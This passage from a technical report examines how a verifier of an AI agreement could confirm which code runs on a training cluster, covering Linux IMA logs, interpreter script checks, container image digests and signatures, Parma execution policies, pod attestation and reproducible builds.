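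The number of files can slow measurement as much as their size. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. If each is a separate file, and each new log line takes the 5.4 milliseconds that Sailer and colleagues measured in 2004, a server spends almost two hours waiting for its TPM. The log would have about 1.28 million lines and occupy well over 100 MB of the Linux kernel's memory, whereas the log for the 2004 web server had a few hundred lines. Packing the images into large files removes most of the waiting but none of the hashing. A month-long job could probably tolerate either delay, but a cluster that runs many short jobs could not.

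The larger difficulty is interpreting the log. Python can run a script with any file name, so the verifier cannot identify program files by their extensions. It would have to account for every line, including those for the dataset, or accept that some unexplained lines might refer to code.

An operator could narrow the problem by keeping all Python files on one file system and having the policy measure every read there. IMA's rules can also select files by the labels that SELinux, a Linux access-control system, gives them, though Wang doubted that labels would make the task manageable. Either approach gives a good record of the declared code, but neither stops Python from reading code elsewhere, which is the case that matters most for an agreement.

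### Interpreters that measure what they read

The interpreter can tell which of its input is program and which is data, so it could request the measurements. Sailer and colleagues tried this in 2004. Their implementation notes, *Inserting Measurement Points*, describe a special file through which any program could ask the Linux kernel to measure a file it had opened. They changed the bash shell to make this request for each script and configuration file before interpreting it. Starting Red Hat Linux 9 with a graphical desktop produced 60 to 70 such measurements.

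IMA hashes the shell when it starts and records the hash in its log. If the hash matches the modified shell, whose source the verifier can inspect, the verifier can trust that the shell requested measurements of its scripts. If the operator used an ordinary shell, the log would contain a different hash. The verifier therefore only has to check a few interpreters to know that thousands of scripts were measured.

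But any interpreter without this change has to be kept off the machine. A container image built on a common Linux distribution may include bash and Perl as well as Python. Sailer and colleagues thought that changing Perl and Java would be straightforward, but expected to need more help from application programmers, who know which inputs matter. *PDRIMA* mentions USIM, a later system by Eckel and colleagues that measures text files IMA does not cover.

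### Python's audit hooks

Python has had a mechanism for such requests since version 3.8, introduced by a proposal called PEP 578. The interpreter signals an event at certain points, such as when it imports a module, compiles text, executes a code object or looks up a function named in a pickle. A program that embeds Python can attach an *audit hook*, a function that runs at each event and can stop the action by raising an error. Standard Python has no hook attached, so the events have no effect.

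Hooks can measure code that IMA can't, because they also fire for `python -c` and for text that a program builds in memory. A verifier could ask for a Python build with a hook that hashes each piece of program text and extends a TPM register with the hash before Python executes the text. IMA would record the hash of this interpreter. The hook runs in the same process as the code it measures, so compiled code in that process could disable it. The extend rule limits the damage, because the register would already reflect any Python text that led to the interference.

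Snippets of generated code that do no I/O would make the resulting log hard to judge. Importing a large library can trigger many small executions, and some of the generated text may vary with the model's size or the order of events. The verifier would probably need either to run the same job on its own machine to learn which hashes to expect, or to receive the generated text, which the operator may want to keep private.

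### The executability check in Linux 6.14

Linux 6.14, released in 2025, gave interpreters a standard way to check with the kernel whether a script is allowed to run. Mickaël Salaün, a Linux kernel developer, had worked on versions of it since 2018. The goal of the final patch series, *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* (Salaün, 2024), was that `./script.py` and `python script.py` should lead to the same result.

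The mechanism extends `execveat`, a system call that starts a program. An interpreter opens the script and calls `execveat` with a new flag, `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. The Linux kernel then runs the checks it would run before starting the file as a program, including file permissions, file system restrictions and any security modules. It returns the result without starting the file, and the interpreter reads the script or refuses to.

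Zohar (2024, *ima*), one of IMA's maintainers, wrote a patch that makes IMA run its existing hook for program starts whenever an interpreter makes the check. A policy that measures every program that starts then also measures every script an interpreter checks this way. This narrow policy would be enough, and the dataset would stay out of the log.

What the interpreter should do with the verdict depends on two *securebits*, settings that a process passes on to the processes it starts. `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` covers scripts in files and `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` covers commands that a user types or passes as an argument. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* gives a purpose for each combination:

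| Restrict file | Deny interactive | What the interpreter should do | Intended setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Make the check, ignore the verdict and run everything | The default, with no threat in mind |
| On | Off | Refuse files that fail, accept commands | Trusted users who might run a bad script by accident |
| Off | On | Run all files, refuse commands | Services whose scripts IMA or a similar system verifies |
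| On | On | Refuse files that fail, and refuse commands | Services that should run only trusted scripts |

Even with both bits off, the check is useful to a verifier, because the interpreter should make the call even when it will ignore the result, and the call causes IMA to measure the script. The securebits matter mainly when the verifier also wants to exclude code that doesn't come from a file.

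The bits are a weak protection against an operator. According to Salaün's patch *security* (2024), any process can set them without special rights, and a companion setting locks them. But the Linux kernel leaves enforcement to the interpreter, so the bits make sense only if the process and all its parent processes are trustworthy. A parent could run its own code instead, or install a filter that hides the bits from the interpreter. The documentation allows for custom interpreters that behave as if both bits were always on. These suit verification better because the verifier knows the hash of the program that contains the rule.

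File permissions cause another problem. In reply to an earlier version of the IMA patch, Berger (2024), in *ima*, pointed out that the check requires execute permission, whereas `python foo.py` has always worked without it. The Linux kernel tests the permission before it reaches IMA's hook, so a script without it fails the check and IMA doesn't log it. Python packages normally install their modules without execute permission, so slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list marking all script libraries as executable among the necessary changes. Whoever builds the image can easily do this, but if they don't, an interpreter that ignores the check's result would run most of the job's Python code unmeasured.

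A script can also change after it is checked but before the interpreter reads it, because the Linux kernel blocks writes to a running program but not to a script. An August 2025 proposal, *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, would let interpreters request the same block for scripts. A read-only image closes most of this gap if the verifier has evidence that the image is read-only.

### Which interpreters make the check

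Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), another Linux system, blocks untrusted files instead of measuring them. In November 2025, Huang explained in *ipe* that IPE, too, could apply its policy to the interpreter but not to the scripts. A month later, Wu (2025) submitted support for the new check in *IPE update for 6.19*. The openEuler distribution has worked on adding the check, with IMA support, to its older Linux 6.6 kernel in a patch series called *Script execution control*.

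CPython, the standard implementation of Python, does not appear to make the check in any release. In *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a discussion on Python's developer forum after Linux 6.14 was released, a contributor offered to add it. Another participant replied that CPython itself would probably not adopt such functions, because users would expect complete protection and the project did not have the staff to promise that, and suggested a custom interpreter with audit hooks instead. The contributor had looked for progress in other interpreters and found only an open issue for Perl, but said there might be more.

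The idea was better received at first. In a 2019 exchange quoted in *PEP 578* (Heimes, 2019), Steve Dower, another Python developer, suggested that the function Python uses to open module files might one day use an earlier version of the flag by default. The check would fit well there because Python reads both module source and cached bytecode through that function. A year later, Heimes (2020) ruled out changing the default interpreter because existing programs depend on its behaviour. He planned a separate, restricted Python that would refuse piped input and `-c` and limit where imports could come from. Salaün links to a prototype for Python, written for an earlier version of the patches.

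Custom interpreters are feasible, at least for an organisation that controls its whole system. Salaün reports that CLIP OS, the hardened Linux system where the idea originated, used the original version of it for more than a decade, with modified versions of Bash, Perl, Python and Java. The parties to an agreement could maintain one such Python build and put its hash on the allowlist. Somebody would have to keep the build current with CPython's security fixes, and operators who had tuned their own Python builds would have to give them up or submit them for review.

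### What the check would still miss

Even a Python that made the check for every script and module would leave gaps. Salaün lists commands that a secure system should forbid because it can't identify where the script came from, such as piping text into Python, passing a file's contents to `python -c`, and starting Python with no script. Python's `multiprocessing` library, which training jobs use to prepare data in parallel, starts helper processes with `python -c` in two of its three modes. A blanket ban on `python -c` would break those modes unless the custom interpreter made an exception for the exact text the library passes.

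It is unclear how interpreters should check pickle checkpoints. According to the Linux kernel documentation, interpreters should check every file that contains what they treat as executable code, and a pickle arguably qualifies. But a modern PyTorch checkpoint is an archive with the pickle inside. PyTorch passes the archive's contents to the pickle loader as bytes in memory, so the loader may have no file to check. Requiring checkpoints to use safetensors would be simpler.

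Script control has nothing to check when code is built in memory. A reader of the patches asked whether an attacker could copy a script into a file that exists only in memory and run it. Salaün answered that an attacker who can create such a file is already running malicious code, so script control comes too late. That is a good answer for a company worried about intruders, but it is less satisfactory when the operator wrote the script, because an approved `train.py` could fetch text over the network and pass it to `exec`, and the log would show only `train.py`.

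The verifier's defence is to read `train.py` before approving its hash. This assumes, as Sailer and colleagues stated in 2004, that if code can change itself, that ability is part of the measured code, and whoever judges the hash can take it into account. A reviewer could find an `exec` call on downloaded text in a few hundred lines of training script and reject the file. PyTorch is far too large to review that way, but its releases are public and many operators use the same ones. One careful review of a release could therefore serve several agreements, if the operators run it unmodified.

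## Identifying and signing container images

Most of the Python text in the example job reaches the server inside a container image, along with the interpreter and PyTorch. A single hash covers every file in the image, which could spare the verifier from judging thousands of files one at a time. If the verifier knew which image a job had started from, it would know the exact contents of `train.py` and `run.yaml`, even if IMA had logged neither. Getting evidence of that hash from a running server is the hard part.

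### Layers, manifest and digest

An image consists of *layers*, which are archives of files stacked in a fixed order. Each layer can add files, replace files from the layers below it, or mark those files as deleted. In the example job, the lowest layer might contain a small Linux distribution, with Python above it, then PyTorch and Triton, and finally `train.py` and `run.yaml`. When an engineer edits `train.py` and rebuilds the image, usually only the top layer changes.

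An industry body sets the common format. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors* defines an image as a set of pieces that refer to each other by hash. Each reference contains the type of the piece, its size in bytes and its *digest*, which is the name of a hash function followed by the hash, as in `sha256:5b0bcabd…`. The *manifest*, a short text file, refers to every layer and to one configuration file, which holds the default command and environment variables. The hash of the manifest identifies the whole image, as Quarkslab's *digging into the oci image specification* explains. Leaving out the sizes and types,

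image digest = H(H(configuration), H(layer 1), …, H(layer n))

If one character of `train.py` changes, the top layer gets a new hash, which changes the manifest and therefore the image digest. A verifier that has the right digest can fetch the image from anyone, including the operator. It hashes the manifest, compares the result with the digest, and repeats the check for each piece the manifest refers to. The standard recommends comparing sizes before hashing, because this leaves a forger fewer files to choose from.

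People usually refer to an image by a *tag*, a name such as `train:latest`. The owner of a registry can move a tag to a different image at any time, so an operator who declares that a job runs `train:latest` has not committed to a particular image. Even a tag that never moves can lead to different software on different servers, because it may refer to an *image index*, which lists one manifest for each type of processor. OCI Playground's *oci image spec* also calls this a "fat manifest". A cluster with both Intel and Arm servers would then run two images under one name, so the verifier should ask for the digest of each manifest.

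According to *content flow*, a documentation page for the container runtime containerd, the runtime unpacks the layers in order and places a writable layer on top. Programs in the container access the result as one file system, which the Linux kernel often assembles with overlayfs. The image digest covers everything below the writable layer, but not the writable layer itself. It covers the image's default command, but not a command that replaces it when someone starts the container.

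### What a signature proves

The digest identifies the image but not who has approved it. Cosign, a tool from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, lets a person or organisation vouch for a digest by signing it.

Cosign's default method needs no long-lived key. Cosign creates a temporary key pair, and the signer logs in to an account, such as an email account. A certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the account. Cosign signs the image digest and adds an entry to Rekor, a public append-only log. To check the signature, Cosign finds the entry, compares its key with the one in the certificate, and confirms that the signature's timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period. The log is necessary because the certificate has usually expired by the time anyone checks the signature.

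The tool's instructions advise signing the digest rather than the tag, since a tag might refer to a different image from the one the signer intended. Signers can also use a fixed key pair. In that case, GoLinuxCloud's *Sign and Verify Container Images with Cosign* warns, the check is only as trustworthy as the channel through which the verifier received the public key, because an attacker who replaces both the image and the key will pass it.

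A valid signature therefore proves that someone who controlled a certain account or key vouched for this digest at about the time recorded in the log. It doesn't show that the image ran, that no other image ran, or what the programs inside do. It also doesn't link the image to its source code; that requires a reproducible build.

In an AI agreement, the value of a signature depends mostly on who signs. An operator that signs its own images adds little to the digest except a date. The date has some use, because if the agreement required operators to log each image before running it, an operator could not invent a harmless image later when questioned. A signature from a reviewer who had read the image's contents would be more useful. That signature would still be valid if the reviewer later found a flaw in the image, so the reviewer would also need to publish a list of withdrawn digests.

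Operators may object to the public log, which could reveal how often they build new training images and which accounts sign them. A log that only the parties can read would avoid this, but outside observers could no longer check it for suspicious entries.

### The gap between the digest and the quote

When a server downloads an image, its runtime can check the image against the digest, and the cluster can refuse images without a valid signature. An ordinary server records neither check's result in the TPM, so the quote the verifier receives does not identify the image.

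*Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* describes a system that checks a machine's boot measurements before admitting it to a cluster run by Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers on many servers. The paper reports that in a test with an unknown Linux kernel, the verifier raised the alarm within 7 seconds. But this attestation covers only the boot, so a machine that passes can run any container that the cluster sends it.

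IMA could narrow the gap by hashing the container's files as programs use them, but the example policy in Keylime's documentation skips overlayfs, with the comment "when containers are used we almost always want to ignore them". Kairos' *Keylime agent*, a guide for a Linux system that runs on many small servers, repeats the exclusion in a policy that otherwise measures every file a process reads. Under that policy, the log would include Python files on the main disk but not those in the container. The exclusion is probably for convenience, because every new image would bring files missing from the allowlist.

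Keylime's ignore patterns are a better way to suppress unwanted alarms than `dont_measure` rules, which stop IMA from recording the files' hashes at all. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* points out that IMA still measures files that match an ignore pattern. Their hashes stay in the log, so the verifier can check them later if something looks suspicious.

If the operator removes the overlayfs rule, the log has lines for files in containers, but none of these lines identifies the container. Containers rely on *namespaces*, a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and networks. IMA does not separate its measurements by namespace, so they cannot be used to attest an individual container, as Blanchard (2023) explains in *In Containers We Trust?*.

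The verifier can partly work around this by unpacking the declared image, hashing every file in it and looking for those hashes in the log. Any log line that matches no file in a declared image or in the operating system needs an explanation. This helps detect undeclared software if the policy measures the scripts too. The verifier still cannot determine which container used a file or what command started that container.

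### Measuring each container separately

Several designs give each container its own measurements. Ferro's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Container Attestation with Linux IMA namespaces* (2023), describes an earlier design called Container-IMA. The Linux kernel keeps a separate list for each container and a simulated register that follows the extend rule. After a measurement, the kernel combines the simulated registers of all containers into one hash and extends PCR 12 with it. The verifier can replay one container's list, check the result against that container's simulated register, and check the register against the TPM's quote.

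Container-IMA also changes runc, the program that starts containers, so that it hashes the image and the configuration at each start and extends PCR 11 with the hashes. This links the image to the quote, and the verifier can trust that link if measurements of the host show that the server ran the modified runc.

Ferro notes that the design cannot verify containers that have already closed, and that it has trouble when a container stops and restarts. The design also depends on the Linux kernel and the verifier sharing a secret, but has no clear method for sharing it.

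Container-IMA uses the secret to protect the privacy of cloud customers. Each customer should see measurements of their own container and learn nothing about the others, including whether any others were running on the server. An AI agreement needs the opposite, because a verifier with a perfect record of the declared serving container still has to find out whether a training container ran beside it.

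Linux developers have worked on IMA namespaces, which would give each container its own measurement list and policy. When Ferro wrote, the work was incomplete, and he pointed out that a container could create a new namespace, run code in it and close it, which would delete the list. His own designs therefore also record each event in every namespace above it, up to the host. The entries in the higher namespaces show that something happened but not what it was. He adapted Keylime to check these lists and reported low delays regardless of the number of containers. For an AI agreement, such an entry would at least give the verifier grounds to demand the details.

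Blanchard proposed measuring images when containers start and separating the file measurements by namespace, using extensions that an administrator can load into a running Linux kernel. Operators could find this easier to accept because it would not require a modified operating system.

All of these designs inherit a weakness in how IMA reads files. Ferro describes how the Linux kernel reads a file once to hash it and again to run it if the file doesn't fit in the memory available for caching. A disk with altered firmware could return the approved file the first time and a different one the second. GPU servers have plenty of memory, but an administrator can make Linux discard its cached files, and the operator also supplies the disks.

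A Linux feature called *dm-verity* removes this weakness for read-only disks by checking data every time it is read. It divides the disk into blocks, normally of 4 KB, and hashes each one. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a block. A 1 GB disk has 262,144 blocks, and their hashes fill 2,048 blocks. Hashing those blocks gives 16 more blocks of hashes, and hashing those 16 gives one block, whose hash is the *root hash*. When a data block is read, the Linux kernel checks it against the hash block above it and continues upwards to the root hash. This takes at most four hashes, and fewer when the kernel has already checked the upper blocks. If the disk returns altered data, the read fails with an error.

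### Parma and the list of permitted actions

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) combines dm-verity with confidential computing to tie whole containers to a hardware report. It is the basis of a commercial service, Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances. Parma is designed to be secure even if an attacker controls all the software on the host, including the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, as long as the processor and its security firmware can be trusted.

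Parma runs a group of containers in one virtual machine, and an AMD processor with a feature called SEV-SNP encrypts that machine's memory. Software on the host still downloads the images and selects which containers to start. It sends requests to a *guest agent*, a program inside the virtual machine that mounts the image layers and starts the containers.

A report on the virtual machine alone would not reveal a malicious container. Johnson and colleagues describe a host that starts the expected containers, waits until they have received a customer's secrets, and then loads another container that lets an attacker in. The report would be accurate when the customer read it and would not change after the attack.

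Their answer is an *execution policy*, a file that lists everything the guest agent may do on the host's orders. It controls 17 kinds of action. For a container to start, the policy must permit its layers, their stacking order, the command, the environment variables, the working directory and the mounts (directories from outside the container's image). Starting another process in a running container and reading a container's logs are separate actions. The policy can also keep track of what has happened, for instance to stop the host from mounting a second disk over one that the agent has already checked.

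The policy reaches the verifier through the hardware report in these steps:

1. While the host loads the virtual machine, the processor hashes its initial contents, including the Linux kernel and the guest agent.
2. The host supplies a hash of the policy, which the processor stores in a field of the report that nobody can change after launch.
3. The host passes the policy itself to the virtual machine, which hashes it again and compares the result with the stored hash.
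4. Software in the virtual machine requests a report and adds data of its own, such as the hash of a public key.
5. The verifier checks the processor's signature against AMD's certificates, then the hash of the virtual machine and the hash of the policy.

If a host supplies the hash of a more permissive policy, the substitution is visible in the report. If it supplies the right hash with the wrong policy, the comparison in step 3 fails.

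Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof by induction. The virtual machine starts in a state that the processor has measured, and each later action either complies with the policy or fails, so the containers always stay within what the policy permits. An IMA log records only past events, so the verifier has to keep polling for new ones. From a Parma report, the verifier also learns the limits on what the host can start in that virtual machine later.

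The limit applies to actions that the host requests, so it doesn't stop an approved script from running downloaded text with `exec`. The proof also assumes that the guest agent and the Linux kernel beneath it have no exploitable flaws, and Johnson and colleagues say that the trusted software could be smaller. The policy records which containers are allowed to start, so if it lists a serving container and a training container, the report is the same whether the operator uses one or both.

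The policy identifies layers by root hash, whereas the manifest lists hashes of the archives that the runtime builds the disks from. A verifier that has approved an image by digest would have to convert the layers with the same tool and compare the resulting root hashes with those in the policy. Parma doesn't require a signature on the image, because the policy already determines which layers the agent accepts.

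The tests used a server with a 32-core AMD processor and 128 GB of memory. They compared ordinary containers with containers in an encrypted virtual machine, both with and without a policy.

| Workload | Slowdown from the encrypted virtual machine | Further slowdown from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| nginx, a web server | Noticeably longer response times | Less than 1% |
| Redis, a database in memory | 18% | About 1% |
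| SPEC2017, a set of processor benchmarks | 13.1% on average | 0.3 percentage points |
| NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server | 26% | About 1% |

The policy adds little overhead because the guest agent consults it only at events such as starts and mounts, which are rare in a long job. Most of the slowdown comes from extra checks on memory access. Individual SPEC2017 programs slowed by 1% to 38%, and the one that reads and writes the most slowed the most. These results transfer poorly to AI training because the description of the test machine mentions no GPU.

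Parma protects a customer, who writes the policy, from the cloud provider that runs the host. In an AI agreement, the cluster's operator may be both customer and provider, so the verifier has to read the policy and compare it with what the operator declared. If the operator declared that the cluster is for serving, the verifier would look for containers, commands or mounts that a serving job doesn't need. It would also need evidence about the rest of the server, because a policy binds only its own virtual machine and the operator could start a second one.

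Updates are another burden, because each change to an image changes the policy, and everyone who relies on the old policy's hash has to accept a new one. Johnson and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases but list more flexible policies as future work. If engineers edit `train.py` several times a day, the operator would need several approvals a day, unless the agreement let reviewers approve the edits in batches afterward.

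### Attesting a single pod

In Kubernetes, the smallest unit that an operator can start is a *pod*, one or more containers that run together on a server. Parma gives each pod its own virtual machine. In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let many pods share a virtual machine while each still gets its own attestation report. The researchers work at the phone maker OPPO and at Phala, which develops confidential computing software.

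Their system uses Intel's TDX, which has registers that work like PCRs. During server setup, an agent records its own configuration in one of these registers. The server then switches permanently to a mode that rejects pods with special privileges, such as access to the host's network or files, and the register stays fixed from then on. When a pod requests a report, the agent uses the Linux kernel to identify the pod. It hashes the pod's identifiers together with a hash of its specification, and the processor signs the result. The specification is the file that describes the pod to Kubernetes, including its images, commands, environment variables, storage and resource limits.

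The specification's hash covers the text of the file. If the file gives an image as `train:latest`, the hash commits the operator to that tag but not to the image's contents, so the verifier should require digests there too. The same applies to storage, which the file identifies by name. Users can also supply their own script to put the specification into a standard form before the agent hashes it, and a verifier would have to check that the script didn't drop any fields.

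Yang and colleagues considered recording each pod in a hardware register instead. They rejected this because pods come and go, the log would keep growing, and a verifier would need the complete history of admitted pods. These are good reasons for a customer who cares about one pod, but the verifier of an AI agreement wants that history. The design they chose gives the verifier strong evidence about pods that request a report and no evidence about the others. Parma's policy is more useful here because it limits everything that can start in the virtual machine, though it doesn't show which permitted container is running. The two methods could be combined, with a policy that limits the pods and a report that identifies which one is running.

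Yang and colleagues tested three pods with different images. Each obtained a valid report, and an attempt to claim another pod's identity failed. Producing a report took about 24 milliseconds. They also compared their system with Confidential Containers, an open-source project that gives each pod its own virtual machine. An idle pod added about 2 MB of memory in their system, on top of 793 MB for the server as a whole, and about 2,075 MB in Confidential Containers. Start-up time averaged 6.25 seconds in their system and 8.85 seconds in Confidential Containers over five runs.

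The memory saving matters to a cloud provider with dozens of small pods per server, but hardly to a training job whose single pod fills a whole GPU server. Yang and colleagues also criticise Confidential Containers, a rival project, for attesting the operating system in the virtual machine but not the images. If they are right, the flaw doesn't come from using one virtual machine per pod, since Parma does that too and checks every image layer. Their own system doesn't yet cover the GPU, which they list as future work.

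### What this fixes in the example job

The table shows how much of the example job each method would fix, assuming that the verifier has the image and trusts the hardware.

| Part of the job | Image digest alone | Policy in the style of Parma |
|---|---|---|
| `train.py`, `run.yaml`, Python and PyTorch | Fixed, if this image ran | Fixed |
| Command line and environment variables | Only the defaults | Fixed, if the policy lists exact values |
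| NVIDIA driver libraries | Not covered | Fixed, if they are part of the measured virtual machine |
| Training dataset | Not covered | Location fixed, contents only with a root hash |
| Writable scratch space | Not covered | Encryption required, contents open |
| Packages installed at start | Not covered | Fixed only if the permitted command names their hashes |
| Commands typed into the running container | Not covered | Forbidden unless the policy lists them |

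The command line and environment variables can change what a job does as much as its code can. An operator could start the approved image with a different configuration file, stored in the dataset's directory, or set `PYTHONPATH`, which adds directories from which Python imports modules, to a directory outside the image. A policy that allows only exact, listed values prevents both. Some variables have to differ between servers, such as the number that identifies each process's place in a distributed job. For those, the policy needs to allow only numbers within a set range.

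The dataset arrives through a mount, and a policy that permits the mount doesn't identify the files behind it. A checkpoint that the job resumes from arrives the same way, and it can contain code if it is in the pickle format. The operator could instead package the dataset as a read-only disk with dm-verity and put its root hash in the policy. For 10 TB of data, the hashes take up about 79 GB. The server then checks each block when it first reads it, so training can start without the long wait for IMA to hash whole files. The operator can't list a root hash for a dataset that changes during the run.

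Scratch space, where a job writes temporary files, starts out empty. Parma encrypts it so that the host cannot read it or change it undetected, although Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the host could put back an older version of a block. Despite the encryption, the container's own programs can still write a script there and run it. GPU kernels that the job compiles may also end up in scratch space, unless the operator ships a signed cache of them.

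Many AI jobs start by installing packages, typically with a line such as `pip install` in a start-up script. The packages come from the network, go into the writable layer and run with the same rights as the code in the image. Their versions may change from day to day. The verifier can find the line by reading the command in the policy and the scripts in the image. It could then ask the operator to install the packages when building the image, or to use pip's option that rejects any package whose hash is not on a list. Installing them at build time is simpler, and the operator only has to rebuild the image when a package changes.

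Engineers also like to open a shell in a running container to find out why a job has stalled. Parma blocks this by default, and Yang and colleagues' system allows it only if the pod's specification permits it. A verifier should check a policy for this permission first, because a person with a shell can enter and run any program without changing the report.

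## Reproducible builds: tying a binary to its source code

Suppose every measurement described so far works. The example job's server sends a log with a line for `libtorch_cuda.so`, the library that holds most of PyTorch's own GPU code, and the hash on that line matches an entry on the verifier's allowlist. The verifier now knows which file the server loaded, but not what the file does, because the file consists of machine code, which is very hard for people to read.

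Programmers write *source code*, and a compiler translates it into a *binary*, a file of machine code. Reviewers read the source, so their work helps the verifier only if there is evidence that the binary on the server came from the source they read. The compiled parts of the job, which do nearly all of the arithmetic, need this evidence, but `train.py` doesn't because it is already source code.

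### From a hash to a claim about source

Reproducible Builds, a project that has worked with Linux distributions for more than ten years, tries to supply that evidence. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies of the files that the publisher specifies. The environment includes the versions of the compiler and other dependencies, the compiler's settings, and variables such as the machine's language. If *h* is the hash in the log, *s* the source and *e* the environment, the verifier builds the source on its own machine and checks whether

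H(build(*s*, *e*)) = *h*

If the values match, the server's file is exactly what this source produces in this environment, and whatever reviewers learned from the source applies to the file, as long as the compiler translates the source faithfully. The verifier learns much less from a mismatch, because somebody may have tampered with the binary, or the build may just have written the current time into it.

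Rebuilding a package from source and comparing the result with the published files can catch attacks that a review of the source would miss. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes how attackers hijacked the automated release process of ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, and put a cryptocurrency miner into the published files. A rebuild from the project's own source would have produced different files.

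The verifier need not rely on one rebuilder. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* uses the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that third parties have confirmed. Several of them can then agree on the correct output and examine any that deviates. In Debian, a large Linux distribution, the official build machine records its build environment in a file. A program called rebuilderd uses this file to recreate the environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the one that Debian distributes. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, counts five or six such rebuilders for Debian and asks for more, so that users don't have to trust only him.

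The parties to an AI agreement could do the same. Each would rebuild the public software on its own machines, and they would add a hash to the allowlist once their results matched. Neither side would then have to trust the other's builds, or Debian's.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

Timestamps are a common cause of differences between builds, and Levsen's slide on these causes lists them six times before it mentions build paths. Most package formats are archives that store a time for each file. *Reproducible builds*, in the documentation of the Python packaging tool Flit, explains that this is the time when the builder's computer wrote its copy, so it differs between computers. The usual fix is to set the environment variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a fixed time, often that of the last change to the source. Tools that support the variable write this time instead of the current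 one.

Other causes have fixes of their own:

- **Build paths.** A compiler may write the name of the directory it worked in into the binary. A compiler option replaces the name with a neutral one. Debian's build log for PyTorch 2.6.0 (2025) shows this option in use, along with one that warns when source code inserts the current date.
- **File order.** A disk can list the files in a directory in any order, and some build tools process them in the order they receive. Sorting the list first solves this.
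- **Parallelism.** If a tool numbers the names it generates as its parallel tasks finish, the numbers depend on which task happens to finish first. The tool can instead derive the names from the files' contents, or run the tasks one at a time.
- **Unpinned dependencies.** A recipe that asks for a package without a version gets the newest one available on the day. A lock file, which lists the exact version of everything the build uses, prevents this.

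Some build inputs are easy to overlook. In its report for May, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes how one rebuilder for the Arch distribution had confirmed the package for `grep`, a text-search tool, and another had not. The results differed because the build downloads translations from a remote server, so a rebuild soon after the original succeeds but a later one may fail.

Closed-source tools are a bigger problem because outsiders can't fix them. *Non-deterministic compilation when anonymous namespaces are used*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes recompiling unchanged code with `nvcc`, NVIDIA's compiler for GPU programs, and getting a different checksum. The compiler had put a number into the name of a private variable, and that number changed from 37308 to 37378 between runs. Newer versions may behave differently, but anyone rebuilding PyTorch's GPU code bit for bit would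 have to check for such effects.

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) shows several of the fixes together in a short example, a small web application in a container image. The original *Dockerfile*, the recipe for building the image, has three lines.

| Step in the recipe | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | A tag, `python:3.11-slim` | An image identified by its digest |
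| Time for new files | The current time | `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| Python packages | The newest `flask` and `requests` | `flask` version 3.0.0 only |
| Start of the digest, first build | 44c6fb81 | 50d70b92 |
| Start of the digest, second build | e391a774 | 50d70b92 |

The repair is incomplete because Flask needs several other packages and the recipe doesn't pin their versions. Two builds on the same afternoon will give matching digests, but one a year later will probably install newer versions and give a different digest. A list of exact versions and hashes for every package would solve this.

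Setting the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` variable may not be enough to make a container image reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, Docker's builder changes the timestamps of files inside an image only if the user turns on an extra option, and `apt-get`, which installs Debian packages, does not use the variable to choose package versions.

### How often rebuilds match

Linux distributions have the best results. On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported matching rebuilds for 97.2% of the packages for Intel and AMD processors in forky, Debian's next release, and for 98.3% of the packages that work on any processor. For trixie, the current stable release, the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%. The rate was 82.7% for trixie's security updates on Intel and AMD processors, where 15 source packages failed to match. So an operator who installs security fixes promptly may be running files that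 no rebuilder has confirmed.

These figures come from rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes. An older Debian service builds each package under deliberately varied conditions to find weaknesses, and an undated results page from Reproducible Builds gives 95.4% for forky. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team argues that the newer test, rebuilding the distributed packages, is the one that matters to users, though some people call it easy. It is also the one that matters to a verifier, who wants to explain a hash from a real server. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, also describes a rule that took effect on 9 May. Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce it, and blocks new versions that stop being reproducible, though the team can grant exceptions.

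Python packages do much worse. Dietrich and White tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular packages from PyPI, the main public collection, with two tools, macaron and oss-rebuild. Macaron produced a package for 68.0% of the releases and oss-rebuild for 56.5%. Only 15.4% of macaron's rebuilds and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's had the same hash as the published package, which for each tool is between 10% and 11% of all the releases they tried. They excluded another 1,731 releases because these contained compiled code, which neither tool attempts to rebuild. The published PyTorch packages also contain compiled code.

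Most of the differences were harmless. A *wheel*, the usual format for Python packages, contains a line identifying the tool that built it and a list of its files' hashes, so a change to the line also changes the list. Dietrich and White wrote daleq4py, which removes such differences according to fixed rules before comparing two wheels. Among rebuilds from matching source, it accepted 60.2% of macaron's and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's. Its verdicts depend on the rules being safe, which people checked by careful reading, without a formal proof.

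The low rates are less of a problem for an IMA log because IMA hashes the individual files that a program opens, and many of the mismatches affect only the wheel's metadata. A verifier could therefore compare each Python file in the published wheel with the source and add the hashes of the matching files to its allowlist.

Container images are hardest to reproduce. Solarin sampled 2,000 public projects with a Dockerfile, and 1,123 of them would build. He built each of those twice with the same tools:

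- 30 (2.7%) gave identical images at once.
- 209 (18.6%) did so after he fixed the timestamps.
- 884 (78.7%) still differed.

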